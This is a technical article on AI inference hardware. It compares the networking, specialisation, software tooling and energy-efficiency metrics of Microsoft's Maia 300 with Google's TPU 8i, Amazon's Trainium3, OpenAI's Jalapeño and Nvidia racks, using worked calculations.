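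In Llama 3.1 70B, the hidden vector has 8,192 numbers, or 16 kilobytes at two bytes each. The model has 80 layers and needs 160 all-reduces per token. For a single token, link speed matters little because a Maia 300 could send 16 kilobytes to each of seven other chips in under a tenth of a microsecond. Most of the time is latency, the delay before even a tiny message arrives. Xu and colleagues estimate that a small message takes at most about 4 microseconds through Maia 200's switches. At 4 microseconds each, 160 all-reduces would take 0.64 milliseconds.

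If Maia 300 has similar latency, the decode step for one user of the 100-billion-weight model would take roughly this long, ignoring the KV cache:

| Chips sharing the model | Reading the weights | Waiting for the network | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 ms | none | 2.8 ms |
| 8 | 0.35 ms | 0.64 ms | 0.99 ms |
| 32 | 0.09 ms | 0.64 ms | 0.73 ms |
| 96 | 0.03 ms | 0.64 ms | 0.67 ms |

Going from 8 chips to 96 makes the reply only about 1.5 times as fast. The KV cache is also harder to divide among more than eight chips. The example model has 8 KV heads, so eight chips can each hold the cache for one head. With more chips, the operator has to store duplicates or split the conversation across chips.

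Link speed matters much more in prefill. For a 10,000-token prompt, each all-reduce adds up 164 MB of numbers, and with eight chips, each chip sends about 1.75 times that amount if the method is efficient. All 160 all-reduces would take 29 milliseconds at Maia 300's full link speed of 1.6 TB/s, while the arithmetic would take 18 milliseconds at peak. Software can hide part of the transfer time by sending some results while the chip computes others, or halve it by sending 8-bit numbers.

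The best way to organise an exchange also depends on its size. In the direct method, every chip sends its data to every other chip at once, which takes only one message delay. In the ring method, the chips pass pieces around a circle. With eight chips this takes at least seven delays in a row, but the ring uses the links more efficiently when there is a lot of data. Xu and colleagues tested both methods on eight Maia 200 chips in two trays, using a related exchange in which every chip collects data from all the others. They reached 78% of the theoretical limit for small messages and 94% for large ones.

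Expert parallelism puts the different experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a small routing step selects the experts for a token, the chip sends the token's hidden vector to the chips that hold those experts, and they send back the results. Every chip may have to send data to every other chip, a pattern called all-to-all, and the destinations change with every token. If many tokens are routed to the same expert, the other chips wait for the one that holds it.

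A fast network can handle the amount of data involved. If 4,000 requests share 96 chips and each token goes to 8 experts as a 16-kilobyte vector, each chip sends about 5.5 MB per layer and receives about as much before the results return. Sending it at 1.6 TB/s takes 3.4 microseconds, about the same as the latency of a single message. Expert parallelism therefore needs fast links and short delays between chips that may be far apart.

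Pipeline parallelism puts whole layers on different chips. One group of chips could hold the first 40 layers and another the last 40, so each token's vector crosses between them only once. This creates little traffic, but it doesn't speed up an individual reply, because each token still has to go through all the layers in order.

### Scale-up and scale-out

Most AI data centres have two networks for their accelerators. The scale-up network connects a limited number of chips with links fast enough for tensor parallelism, so software can treat them almost as one machine. The scale-out network connects these groups at lower speed but can reach far more chips. A model that fits inside one scale-up group avoids the slower network. On Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, the scale-up network runs at 450 GB/s per chip, nine times the scale-out network's 50 GB/s, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

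A pod, which Microsoft calls a superpod, is the largest group of chips that one scale-up network connects. Amazon's equivalent is the UltraServer, which has up to 144 Trainium3 chips. A scale-out network can connect hundreds of thousands of these chips across many UltraServers, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers*. Clusters that large are mainly useful for training.

The two networks usually differ in how they work as well as in speed. Deutscher explains that a chip sending data to another rack normally needs help from the server's main processor or a separate network card. Microsoft designed Maia 300 to work without this help.

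### Maia 300, from tray to superpod

Each Maia 300 tray holds four accelerators, system memory, storage, cooling and a host processor, the ordinary server chip that runs the operating system and prepares work for the accelerators. Earlier racks needed separate trays for the host processors, and removing these made room for 24 accelerator trays, or 96 accelerators, in each rack.

Each accelerator has 32 Ethernet ports of 400 gigabits per second, according to ServerNews. Together they carry 1.6 TB/s in each direction, about an eleventh of the chip's memory bandwidth. Some ports directly connect pairs of accelerators within a tray. The others lead to the rack's six switch chips, which sit in three liquid-cooled trays and connect all 96 accelerators. These connections are electrical, which works over the short distances inside a rack. For longer distances, Microsoft uses optical links to a second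 tier of switches, which joins up to 128 racks into a superpod of 12,288 accelerators.

Maia 200's network divided its bandwidth very differently. Each chip had 28 ports of the same speed, but 20 of them led only to the other three chips in its tray. That left 8 ports, or 400 GB/s, for traffic outside the tray. Each first-tier switch served 48 chips and had three times as much bandwidth to those chips as to the second tier. When all 48 sent data through the second tier at once, each had only about 133 GB/s.

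On Maia 300, each chip can send up to 750 GB/s to other racks, more than five times as much as before. The fast group has also grown from four chips in a tray to the 96 in a rack, which makes tensor parallelism practical across many more chips. According to Peddie, Microsoft keeps tensor parallelism within a rack and allows expert and pipeline parallelism to extend across racks. The numbers above support this division. At 750 GB/s, the 5.5 MB exchange between experts would take 7.3 microseconds instead of 3.4, which is tolerable. The heavy all-reduce traffic of a long prompt would also take twice as long, and there is little reason to accept that delay when a rack already has more chips than tensor parallelism can use well.

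### One protocol inside and between racks

Maia 300 uses the same Ethernet-based protocol inside a rack and between racks. A program can send data to any accelerator in the superpod with the same commands, and the accelerator starts the transfer itself, without the host processor or a separate network card.

The engineering paper on Maia 200 describes how such a transfer can work. The receiving chip reserves space in its memory and sends the address to the other chip. The sender's network circuits then write the data directly into that space, in packets that can take different routes and arrive in any order. Counters on both chips record when the transfer is complete, and the next step of the program can start as soon as the counter reaches the right value. The host processor is not involved, and neither chip needs an extra copy of the data.

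Like Maia 300, Maia 200 used a shared protocol within and between racks, according to Microsoft's launch post for the older chip. Maia 300 has much more bandwidth, and Deutscher reports that its network can divide that bandwidth differently for each workload, giving more to traffic inside the rack (scale-up) or between racks (scale-out). With two separate networks, unused scale-out bandwidth can't carry scale-up traffic.

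The shared network is especially useful for running prefill and decode on separate groups of chips. When both run on the same chips, a long prompt can hold up everyone else's replies. A 10,000-token prompt would pause them for at least 145 milliseconds on one Maia 300. Software can reduce the pause by handling the prompt in small pieces between decode steps, but the prompt then takes longer. With separate groups, decode can continue at a steady pace.

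The separation adds the time needed to move the KV cache. At 750 GB/s, one Maia 300 could send the 21 GB cache of the earlier 131,072-token conversation to another rack in about 29 milliseconds. Over a 50 GB/s scale-out link like the H100's, it would take 430 milliseconds. Prefill for that prompt would take one Maia 300 at least 1.9 seconds, so the slower transfer would add a noticeable but tolerable delay. A system can also start sending the first layers' cache while it computes the later ones. The difference in transfer time matters more for agents, which repeatedly send the model new text.

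A single network also lets scheduling software move a failed accelerator's work to a spare in another rack of the superpod, and Peddie notes that the programs running on the chips don't have to change. But different kinds of traffic now compete for the same links, so a 21 GB cache transfer could delay the tiny all-reduce messages that a decode step is waiting for. Maia 200's network can prioritize some messages, and Maia 300's will presumably need to do the same.

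### TPU 8i, Trainium and Jalapeño

Google connects most of its TPUs in a torus, a grid in which each row and column closes into a ring. Data passes between neighbouring chips until it reaches its destination, and each step is called a hop. A torus needs no packet switches and suits training, in which chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours. The TPU 8t, a training chip, still uses a torus, with 9,600 chips in a pod.

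The distances between chips in a torus are a problem for all-to-all traffic. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives the example of 1,024 chips in an 8 × 8 × 16 torus. Each dimension is a ring, so the farthest chip is half a ring away in each, or 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops in total.

TPU 8i uses a layout called Boardfly instead. Each board has four chips, and eight boards form a group of 32 chips, with copper cables connecting every board directly to the other seven. A pod has up to 36 groups, or 1,152 chips, and every two groups have a direct optical connection. The longest route is seven hops, which fits a path of three hops in the first group, one between groups and three in the last. Google expects up to 50% lower latency for communication-heavy work. It also says a pod has up to 1,024 active chips, which is 32 of the 36 groups. The other four groups may be spares,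 but Gupta and Mugazambi don't explain the difference.

The links between groups pass through optical circuit switches, which steer the light itself from one fibre to another along paths that the operator has set up in advance. This adds almost no delay, and the operator can change the paths to bypass a failed group. Unlike an ordinary switch, an optical circuit switch can't route each packet by its address, so the chips have to pass traffic along themselves.

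Amazon's Trainium3 also replaced a two-dimensional torus with switches, which connect every chip in an UltraServer to every other. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture* describes two versions of the UltraServer. The smaller has 64 chips, in four servers of 16, and the larger has 144, in 36 servers of four. In the larger version, one level of switches connects the chips within a server and a second level connects the servers. Converge Digest's *AWS Launches Trainium3 UltraServers to Scale Frontier AI* gives the network's latency as below 10 microseconds, which is too imprecise to compare with Microsoft's figure of 4 microseconds.

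Outside the UltraServer, Trainium3 has far less bandwidth than Maia 300. The larger UltraServer has 28,800 gigabits per second of scale-out networking for its 144 chips, or 25 GB/s each. A Maia 300 can send 30 times as much to another rack. Amazon's customers therefore have a strong reason to run both a model's prefill and its decode within one UltraServer. This is easy for most models, because the 144 chips have 20.7 TB of memory, 37 times the size of Ergo's weights.

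OpenAI has published the least about its network. Its 2025 plan with Broadcom was to use Broadcom's Ethernet equipment for both scale-up and scale-out. That resembles Microsoft's approach more than Google's or Amazon's, but OpenAI's scale-up and scale-out networks may be separate, whereas Maia 300 combines them into one.

| | Maia 200 | Maia 300 | TPU 8i | Trainium3 | Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
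| Largest pod | 6,144 chips | 12,288 chips | 1,152 chips | 144 chips | – |
| Layout | Direct links in the tray, two tiers of switches | Direct links between pairs, two tiers of switches | Boardfly with optical circuit switches | Two levels of switches | Ethernet |
| Link bandwidth per chip | 1.4 TB/s each way | 1.6 TB/s each way | 2.4 TB/s | about 2.2 TB/s | – |

The bandwidth figures may not be directly comparable. Microsoft counts one direction only. Google Cloud gives 19.2 terabits per second (2.4 TB/s) for TPU 8i, and Amazon gives 2,048 GiB/s for Trainium3, but neither says whether its figure covers one direction or both. Maia 300 has more bandwidth than either chip if those figures are two-way totals, which would mean 1.2 TB/s each way for TPU 8i and 1.1 TB/s for Trainium3, but less than either if they cover one direction.

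### Fewer hops, and how large a pod should be

The number of hops matters because decode runs many exchanges in sequence. If each hop takes 0.3 microseconds, an assumed but plausible value, the longest route takes 4.8 microseconds in the torus and 2.1 in Boardfly. An exchange finishes only when the slowest message arrives, so the longest route matters more than the average one. Over 160 exchanges, the difference adds up to 0.43 milliseconds per token.

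A chat service that produces a token every 20 milliseconds would barely benefit. At 1,000 tokens per second, though, each token has only one millisecond, and 0.43 of it is a large share. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens before it answers would finish about four seconds sooner. (Hop counts don't allow a comparison between Google's design and the other two, because a hop through a chip and a pass through a packet switch take different amounts of time.)

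A larger pod doesn't shorten these delays and may lengthen them, since distant chips need more hops or another tier of switches. In training, every chip contributes to the same set of weights, but inference doesn't need all the chips in a data centre to work together. Two groups can each hold a copy of the model and serve different users without exchanging anything. Once a group is large enough for the weights, the caches and a batch of the right size, adding a second group is often a better use of new chips than enlarging the first.

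The main reason to join even more chips is to run mixture-of-experts models, which use very large batches. Spreading the experts over more chips leaves more memory on each chip for the requests' caches, but the benefit shrinks once each chip holds only one or two experts per layer. Google's pod sizes are consistent with this, with 9,600 chips for training and 1,152 for inference.

Failures also limit how many chips should share one copy of a model, because losing one chip can stop all the others. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a copy spread over 96 chips would lose one about every 19 days, and a copy spread over all 12,288 would lose one about every three and a half hours. Microsoft is therefore unlikely to run a single copy across a whole superpod. It can instead run many copies side by side, resize the prefill and decode groups as demand changes, and replace a failed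 chip with a spare in any rack.

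## How specialised each chip is, and how it is programmed

Microsoft and OpenAI design their chips only for inference, Google sells separate chips for training and inference, and Amazon uses Trainium for both. Because Maia chips mostly answer requests, Microsoft could make their network simpler than a training cluster's. The processors reflect similar trade-offs, and the capabilities designers gave up are a better measure of specialisation than a chip's name.

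### What an inference chip leaves out

According to Dighe and Levin, Maia 200 multiplies 4-bit (FP4) numbers eight times as fast as numbers in BF16, the 16-bit format common in training. That works out to about 1.3 petaFLOPS in BF16, compared with 10.1 in FP4.

Training needs the extra bits because each step changes the weights only slightly. Between 1 and 2, BF16 can represent only multiples of 1/128 (about 0.008), and FP4 can represent only 1.5. If a weight is 1 and a training step adds 0.001, the result rounds back to 1 in either format. Training systems therefore usually keep a 32-bit copy of the weights for the updates and do the large multiplications in 16 or 8 bits. Inference doesn't update the weights, so developers can round them once and check that the model still works.

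Dighe and Levin also say that inference needs only moderate synchronisation between chips, which let Microsoft leave out the separate scale-out network that a training cluster uses. Leaving it out saves power and money but makes Maia 200 a poor choice for training a large model from scratch.

The chip can still help with training. Microsoft's launch post for Maia 200 says the company's Superintelligence team will use it for reinforcement learning and to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by a model. Maia chips could generate the text for both while GPUs update the weights.

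OpenAI (2026) describes Jalapeño as "a blank-slate design for modern LLM inference" and says it should work with all large language models (LLMs), including those from other companies. Without published specifications, it's hard to say how much flexibility the designers gave up. It may be less than the description suggests, since Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* reports that OpenAI is considering its own chips for training as well.

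### One chip or two

Google has separate chips for training (TPU 8t) and inference (TPU 8i). Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both can run various workloads, but each is more efficient at its own job. A pod of 9,600 TPU 8t chips has 121 exaFLOPS and two petabytes of HBM, or about 12.6 petaFLOPS and 208 GB per chip. TPU 8i has 10.1 petaFLOPS and 288 GB. If both petaFLOPS figures are FP4 peaks, the inference chip has about 1.7 times as much memory per petaFLOPS.

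The inference chip also has a dedicated circuit for collective operations such as all-reduce, which Google says cuts their on-chip latency by up to a factor of five. Specialising means Google has to design, test and manufacture a second chip, and forecast how many of each it will need. Google can use surplus training chips for inference, but less efficiently.

Microsoft also planned a dedicated training chip but dropped it in early 2024, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft’s Braga AI chip faces six-month delay, trails Nvidia’s Blackwell*, which draws on reporting by The Information, a technology news site.

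Amazon instead merged its training and inference lines. Introl's *Amazon Trainium and Inferentia* notes that Amazon has announced no third generation of Inferentia and seems to prefer improving Trainium for both jobs. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in 2025 that Trainium generated most of the tokens in Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, according to Constellation Research's *AWS re:Invent 2025 to feature Trainium3, scaling secure AI agents*.

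The best reason to use one chip for both training and inference is that the owner can move it between them. Suppose demand for inference averages 70% of its peak. A company with inference-only chips has to buy enough for the peak, so 30% of that capacity is idle on average. If general chips could use all of that idle capacity for training, an inference-only chip would need to do 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as much work per dollar to break even. The real break-even point is probably lower, because inference-only chips can generate synthetic data or do other work that isn't urgent in quiet hours, and a large training run can't easily grow and shrink every day.

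Amazon has since added some specialisation of its own with Trainium3SR, whose extra chip handles only decode.

### Models that change faster than chips

The main objection to a narrowly specialised chip is that AI models may change before the chip is finished, or soon after. Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI and infrastructure, acknowledges that hardware takes much longer to develop than software, and says Google had to anticipate the growth in inference several years ahead.

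Maia 100 is an example of the risk. Microsoft developed it in 2019 and originally meant it for image processing, according to The Decoder. In mid-2025, a year and a half after announcing the chip, Microsoft was reportedly still only testing it internally. TechSpot attributes the limited use to Microsoft having designed the chip before the surge in large language models.

Nearly all models still spend most of their arithmetic on multiplying large matrices, which all of these chips can do. The riskier design choice is the balance between arithmetic and memory bandwidth. Diffusion language models, for example, refine a whole block of tokens at once instead of writing one token after another. Each read of the weights then serves many tokens, so generating text becomes more like prefill and depends less on bandwidth. If such models replaced the current kind, Maia 300's advantage over Maia 200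 could shrink from the 2.6-fold gain in bandwidth towards the 1.4-fold gain in arithmetic. Longer conversations, by contrast, would make the bandwidth more valuable.

General chips also face this risk, since their ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth is fixed at manufacture too, but their owners can give them different work. Smaller specialised features pose less of a risk. If future models stopped using softmax, Maia 300's special instructions for it would go unused, but the programmable vector engine could still run whatever replaced it.

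### Why Maia 200 was late

Microsoft wanted Maia 200, then code-named Braga, in its data centres in 2025. In June of that year, Reuters' *Microsoft's next-gen AI chip production delayed to 2026, The Information reports* (2025) reported that mass production would slip by at least six months, citing The Information, which had spoken to three people involved in the project. The reported causes were unexpected design changes, a staff shortage and high turnover.

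The Decoder reports that Microsoft added features OpenAI had requested, and the chip became unstable in simulations. It also reports that managers still insisted on the original date for freezing the design, and that the pressure led to a wave of resignations. Some teams lost up to 20% of their members, according to TechSpot.

The reports don't say what new features OpenAI wanted. If it wanted them because its models had changed, the delay is an example of the problem that critics of narrow chips describe, but OpenAI may have asked for something that any good inference chip would have needed from the start. Staff shortages would also delay a general-purpose chip. HotHardware's *Microsoft Unveils Maia 200 AI Accelerators To Boost Cloud AI Independence* notes that such delays are common in custom silicon. The detailed account comes from one news outlet's anonymous sources, and Microsoft did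 not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. The January 2026 launch fits the reported delay but doesn't confirm the reasons for it.

Microsoft seems to have moved quickly once it had the first finished chips. According to the launch post, AI models were running on them within days, and the first rack was in a data centre in less than half the time of comparable programmes. Microsoft attributes this speed to detailed simulations of the chip, network and software before manufacture. This is compatible with the delay, because the reported trouble came during design.

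The effect on later chips is less clear. The Decoder listed two successors, Braga-R for 2026 and Clea for 2027, and identified Clea as Maia 300. TrendForce's *Microsoft Reportedly Eyes 2027 Interim AI Chip Amid In-House Design Delays* (July 2025) described a reported plan to combine two Braga chips into an interim product for 2027, probably called Maia 280. Microsoft now plans to release Maia 300 in 2027. That matches the original date if Maia 300 is still the Clea design, but Microsoft may have given the name to a different design.

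### Jalapeño's nine months

OpenAI took nine months to get Jalapeño from an initial design to tape-out, when the final design goes to the manufacturer. It believes this is the fastest development of any high-performance custom chip. Its announcement at one point describes the nine months as "from design to production", which is misleading because a chip still has to be manufactured and tested after tape-out.

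OpenAI had engineering samples by 24 June 2026, so the nine months must have begun by September 2025, before it announced the partnership with Broadcom in October. They probably began earlier, because making the samples takes months. Axios reports that OpenAI expects the first commercial use by the end of 2026 and large-scale use in 2027. Getting from initial design to large-scale use would therefore take at least 15 months, which is still quick.

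Several things could explain the speed. OpenAI knew which models it wanted to run, and Broadcom had experience turning designs into silicon. OpenAI also used its own models to speed up parts of the design and optimisation, but it doesn't say how much time they saved. Amazon reports that agents did months of chip-design work in under a week, which also suggests that AI can speed up the process, but the report covers only some of the tasks.

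Jalapeño may also have avoided one of Maia 200's problems, which was that Microsoft had to respond to requests from a partner. OpenAI employs both its model developers and its chip designers, so they should be able to settle requirements earlier, though OpenAI hasn't said how many late changes it made.

Designing chips quickly only partly answers the objection that models change. A company that can design a chip in nine months can replace it sooner with a better one, but it can't change the chips it has already installed. If Jalapeño enters service in volume in 2027 and stays there for four years, it will have to run models from 2030 and 2031.

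### From a model to instructions for the chip

Developers usually describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch, a programming library of ready-made operations on large tables of numbers. A compiler translates the description into instructions for a particular chip and decides the order of the work and where to put the data. Low-level routines called kernels then do the work, such as multiplying matrices, comparing tokens or exchanging data with other chips. Serving software such as vLLM and SGLang groups users' requests into batches and manages their KV caches.

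The quality of a kernel can matter as much as the hardware. Take attention, the step that compares each token with the others. Llama 3.1 70B makes 64 sets of comparisons in every layer. With a 10,000-token prompt, a simple kernel that compares every pair of tokens produces

64 × 10,000 × 10,000 = 6.4 billion scores per layer

or 12.8 GB at two bytes each. Maia 200 would need about 3.7 milliseconds to write these scores to HBM and read them back, which adds up to 0.29 seconds over 80 layers. The multiplications with the model's weights take only 0.14 seconds at the chip's FP4 peak.

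A better kernel works on one small block of scores at a time. A block of 512 by 512 takes up half a megabyte and fits into the 3 MiB of SRAM in one of Maia 200's tiles. The kernel calculates the scores, uses them to update a running average of the tokens' values, then discards them, so the full table never goes to HBM. Dighe and Levin recommend keeping attention data in the tiles' SRAM for this reason.

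The best block size depends on how much SRAM a chip has and how its circuits move data. A kernel that is fast on one chip may be slow on another, or not run at all. Microsoft wrote, when discussing Maia 100, that AI hardware usually needs kernels specific to the chip.

### The tools for each chip

CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, is the standard the other chips' software has to match. It dates from 2007 and includes mature libraries such as cuBLAS for matrix arithmetic and NCCL for communication between GPUs. Researchers often write new kernels for Nvidia GPUs first, so users of other chips have to wait for compatible versions or write their own.

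| | Maia | TPU | Trainium | Nvidia GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main frameworks | PyTorch | JAX, PyTorch | PyTorch, JAX | PyTorch, JAX |
| Main software stack | Maia SDK | XLA compiler and its libraries | Neuron | CUDA |
| Tools for custom kernels | Triton, NPL | Pallas | NKI | CUDA C++, Triton |

The Maia SDK (software development kit) lets programmers choose between convenience and control. In Triton, an open-source language that OpenAI developed, they write a kernel in terms of blocks of data, and a compiler handles many of the details. They can then use the same source code as a starting point on different chips. In their Hot Chips slides on Maia 100, Xu and Ramakrishnan (2024) recommended Triton for portability and Microsoft's own lower-level interface for the highest performance. On Maia 200, programmers who want more control can use NPL (Nested Parallel Language) to specify how data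 moves and where it sits in SRAM.

The SDK also has a simulator, so developers can start before they have a chip, and tools for converting models to fewer bits and checking the results. Checking is an important part of porting because code can run without errors on a new chip and still give worse answers if the chip rounds numbers differently.

Google has had much longer to develop its software. JAX is a Python library for numerical programs, and XLA compiles those programs for the TPU, combining operations where possible so that the chip accesses memory less often. ITPro's *What is Microsoft Maia?* contrasts the TPU's decade of software work with Maia 100, a first-generation chip that Microsoft had tuned mainly for its own services. Vahdat lists native support for PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang on both new TPUs, so developers who prefer PyTorch no longer have to switch to JAX.

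AWS promises Trainium users "No porting, no friction" for existing code in PyTorch, vLLM and other common tools. This is plausible for models made of standard operations, but a model that depends on kernels written in CUDA still needs replacements for them. Even a model that works immediately may not run fast. To speed it up, customers can write their own kernels in NKI (Neuron Kernel Interface), which gives them the same low-level access that AWS's engineers use. Jonathan Gray of Anthropic said at Amazon's re:Invent conference in 2025 that Anthropic's tuned kernels kept the matrix-multiplication circuits 60% busy on Trainium2 and over 90% busy on Trainium3.

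OpenAI's announcement of Jalapeño doesn't describe a kit for outside programmers. OpenAI says it designed the chip with its own kernels and serving software in mind, so it may not need such a kit at first.

### Who can afford to port a model

Porting costs about the same whether a model then answers a thousand requests or a trillion, so it is much cheaper per request for a company that runs a few models at enormous scale. Suppose it takes five engineers a year to move a model to a new chip and tune it, at a total cost of $2 million. Microsoft says Maia 200 delivers 30% more performance per dollar than the newest other hardware in its fleet, which would make the same work about 23% cheaper. The move then pays for itself within a year if the model's computing bill is above

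$2 million ÷ 0.23 ≈ $8.7 million

A service with a $1 billion bill would save $230 million. A cloud customer with a $1 million bill would save $230,000 a year if the provider passed on the whole difference, and would need almost nine years to recover the cost. By then it would probably have changed both the model and the chip.

Large companies also have to repeat some of this work. Three models on two kinds of chip make six combinations to test and maintain, and each new model may need new kernels. But related models share many operations, so a company that controls its own models can reuse most of its code by keeping their designs similar, which a cloud provider can't ask thousands of customers to do.

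Microsoft has avoided much of the problem by running the services itself. Frontier's *Microsoft Maia 300 Shifts AI Competition to Integrated Inference* (2026) reports that outside customers can't rent Maia directly, so they use Microsoft's services and have no code to port to the chip. Frontier warns that they may instead come to depend on the interfaces and behaviour of those services. DeMichillie (2026), in *Maia 200 Aims to Lower AI Inference Costs*, expected Maia 200 to be most useful to customers with custom models. Porting matters most to these customers, who would need either access to the chip or a Microsoft service that does the porting for them.

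AI coding tools could change this calculation, and they are well suited to writing kernels. An agent can compare a new kernel's output with that of a version known to work, measure its speed, and try again repeatedly without human help. But the evidence so far is indirect. OpenAI and Amazon have reported that AI accelerated the design of their chips, but their reports don't include how much engineering time it saved in moving a model from one chip to another. If AI cut the assumed $2 million cost to $200,000, a customer with a yearly bill of about $870,000 could recover it within a year.

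## Energy efficiency and what tokens per megawatt measures

A large data centre can run out of power before money or floor space. Its grid connection, cooling and backup generators limit how much power its chips can draw, and expanding them usually takes longer than buying more chips. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) write in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, that OpenAI is in this position. A company with a fixed power supply can answer more requests only by getting more tokens from the same energy.

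Microsoft's headline measure for Maia 300 describes this directly:

tokens per megawatt = tokens per second ÷ power in megawatts

A watt is one joule per second, so tokens per second per megawatt is a measure of tokens per joule, as Shan and colleagues point out. One token per joule equals a million tokens per second per megawatt.

The result depends heavily on what the chip is doing. Take the earlier 100-billion-weight model, stored at 4 bits per weight, on a Maia 300. The chip's share of its rack's power is 1.74 kW. At peak speed and full power, the results would be:

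| Work on the chip | Tokens per second | Tokens per joule | Energy for a 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user, very short conversation | 360 | 0.21 | 1.3 watt-hours |
| 11 users, 131,072 tokens of context each | 690 | 0.40 | 0.7 watt-hours |
| 190 users, very short conversations | 69,000 | 40 | 0.007 watt-hours |

The best result is about 190 times the worst on the same chip with the same model, so a tokens-per-megawatt figure means little without the conditions that produced it.

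### What has to match before two figures can be compared

Tokens per megawatt depends most obviously on the model being run. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports 85,448 tokens per second per kilowatt for Jalapeño on GPT-OSS 120B, an open model with about 120 billion weights, and 18,195 on Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion.

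Tokens per megawatt also depends on which tokens are counted. OpenAI calls its figures "mixed", apparently because they include both prompt and answer tokens. Each request in the test had about 8,000 prompt tokens and 1,000 answer tokens, so the model would have generated only about a ninth of the tokens counted.

Throughput figures can easily mislead when some count only output tokens and others count input tokens too. *Following the Bottleneck* (2026), from the makers of the vLLM serving software, reports results for MiniMax M3, an open model, on AMD's MI355X GPU. One setup reached 943.5 output tokens per second per GPU, and another reached 6,370.5 total tokens per second per GPU. The second figure is almost seven times the first, but at 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, it corresponds to only about 708 output tokens per second per GPU.

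The effects of number precision and the state of the software are hard to separate. In the same project, the 4-bit version of the model rose from 212 to 717 output tokens per second per GPU after tuning, on the same four GPUs. A comparison with a custom chip before the tuning would have understated the GPU's throughput by a factor of more than three.

Response speed can change a comparison even more, so a company could honestly advertise very different ratios for the same two chips running the same model. On DeepSeek R1, another open model, OpenAI's best result for Jalapeño was 1.7 times the best result for Nvidia's GB300 in tokens per kilowatt. When OpenAI required both systems to give each user 169 tokens per second, Jalapeño's result was 104 times the GB300's. The GB300 could reach that speed, its highest in the test, only by serving very few users at once, while Jalapeño could still run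 a large batch.

The number of simultaneous requests, or batch size, is part of the same trade-off. A fair test either fixes the speed each user gets and allows the batch size to differ between systems, or measures results over a range of speeds.

Tokens per megawatt also depends on which power is counted. Maia 300's TDP is 950 W, so a megawatt powers 1,053 chips if only the chips count. If the whole rack counts, including its switches, host processors and cooling, a megawatt powers 575. If the building's cooling and power conversion add another 20%, an assumed but reasonable figure, it powers 479. The same chip's tokens per megawatt would fall by more than half between the first count and the last.

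The building's share also varies by site. Liquid removes more than 80% of the heat from a Maia 300 rack, and air cools the memory and storage, according to Peddie. Microsoft can connect the rack to a building's water supply or, in an older air-cooled data centre, add a heat exchanger. The same rack could therefore produce a different number of tokens per megawatt in two Microsoft buildings.

Power can also mean the amount a system draws or the amount an operator reserves for it. Operators normally reserve enough for the peak, so some of it goes unused most of the time. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* says the company's power-management software can fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same megawatt budget. The extra GPUs would share the same supply, so output would probably rise by less than 40%, but the gain might still cancel much of a custom chip's lead in tokens per megawatt.

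Tokens from different models aren't equally useful. A model that needs 10,000 tokens to solve a problem uses more energy than one that needs 2,000, unless it produces tokens at least five times as efficiently. *Measuring Intelligence Efficiency of Local AI* (2025) instead proposes dividing a model's accuracy on a set of tasks by the power it uses. When two chips run the same model, checking that the answers are equally good is usually enough. SemiAnalysis did this for Jalapeño with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the scores were on par with those on Nvidia's chips.

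### Microsoft's 40% and the power of a rack

Microsoft projects that Maia 300 will produce 40% more tokens per megawatt than "leading GPU-based systems", which Deutscher thinks are probably Nvidia's. InfoQ reports that practitioners have questioned the claim. Nobody outside the company can reproduce the figure without knowing which GPU system, model and response speed Microsoft used for the comparison and how it counted power.

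Rack power is easier to compare. A full Maia 300 rack draws up to 167 kW, or 1.74 kW for each of its 96 accelerators. The usual figure for Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs, is about 142 kW, or 1.97 kW each. Maia 300 therefore needs about 12% less power per chip.

Efficiency depends on how many tokens each chip produces as well as how much power it draws. If a GB300 produced 13% more tokens than a Maia 300, their tokens per megawatt would be equal. For Microsoft's 40% advantage to hold against the GB300, each Maia 300 would have to produce about 24% more tokens than each GB300.

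GB300 is also the wrong comparison for 2027 because it belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and Shan and colleagues report that systems with the newer Rubin GPU were starting to ship in August 2026. 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, a guide from a server maker, puts the 72-GPU Vera Rubin rack at roughly 190 to 230 kW or more, which is 2.6 to 3.2 kW per GPU. Maia 300 could have a 40% lead over that rack in tokens per megawatt even if each chip produced only 76 to 92% as many tokens as a Rubin GPU.

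Whether it can depends on the work. The next table divides each rack's peak memory bandwidth and peak FP4 arithmetic by its power. Jalapeño's figures come from Shan and colleagues, who report 15.4 TB/s of bandwidth and, for a revised version called B0, 13.4 petaFLOPS in MXFP4. By the earlier calculation, Jalapeño would read the 100-billion-weight model in 3.2 milliseconds, compared with 2.8 for Maia 300. Its rack power of 160 kW includes a separate rack of host processors. The GB300 row uses Nvidia's specifications, and the Rubin row uses the 35 petaFLOPS per GPU that Shan and colleagues give for ordinary dense arithmetic.

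| Rack | Chips | Power | Power per chip | Bandwidth per kW | Peak FP4 per kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 300 | 96 | 167 kW | 1.74 kW | 10.3 TB/s | 7.9 petaFLOPS |
| Jalapeño | 128 | about 160 kW | 1.25 kW | 12.3 TB/s | 10.7 petaFLOPS |
| Nvidia GB300 NVL72 | 72 | about 142 kW | 1.97 kW | 4.1 TB/s | 7.6 petaFLOPS |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 190–230 kW | 2.6–3.2 kW | 7.0–8.4 TB/s | 11.0–13.3 petaFLOPS |

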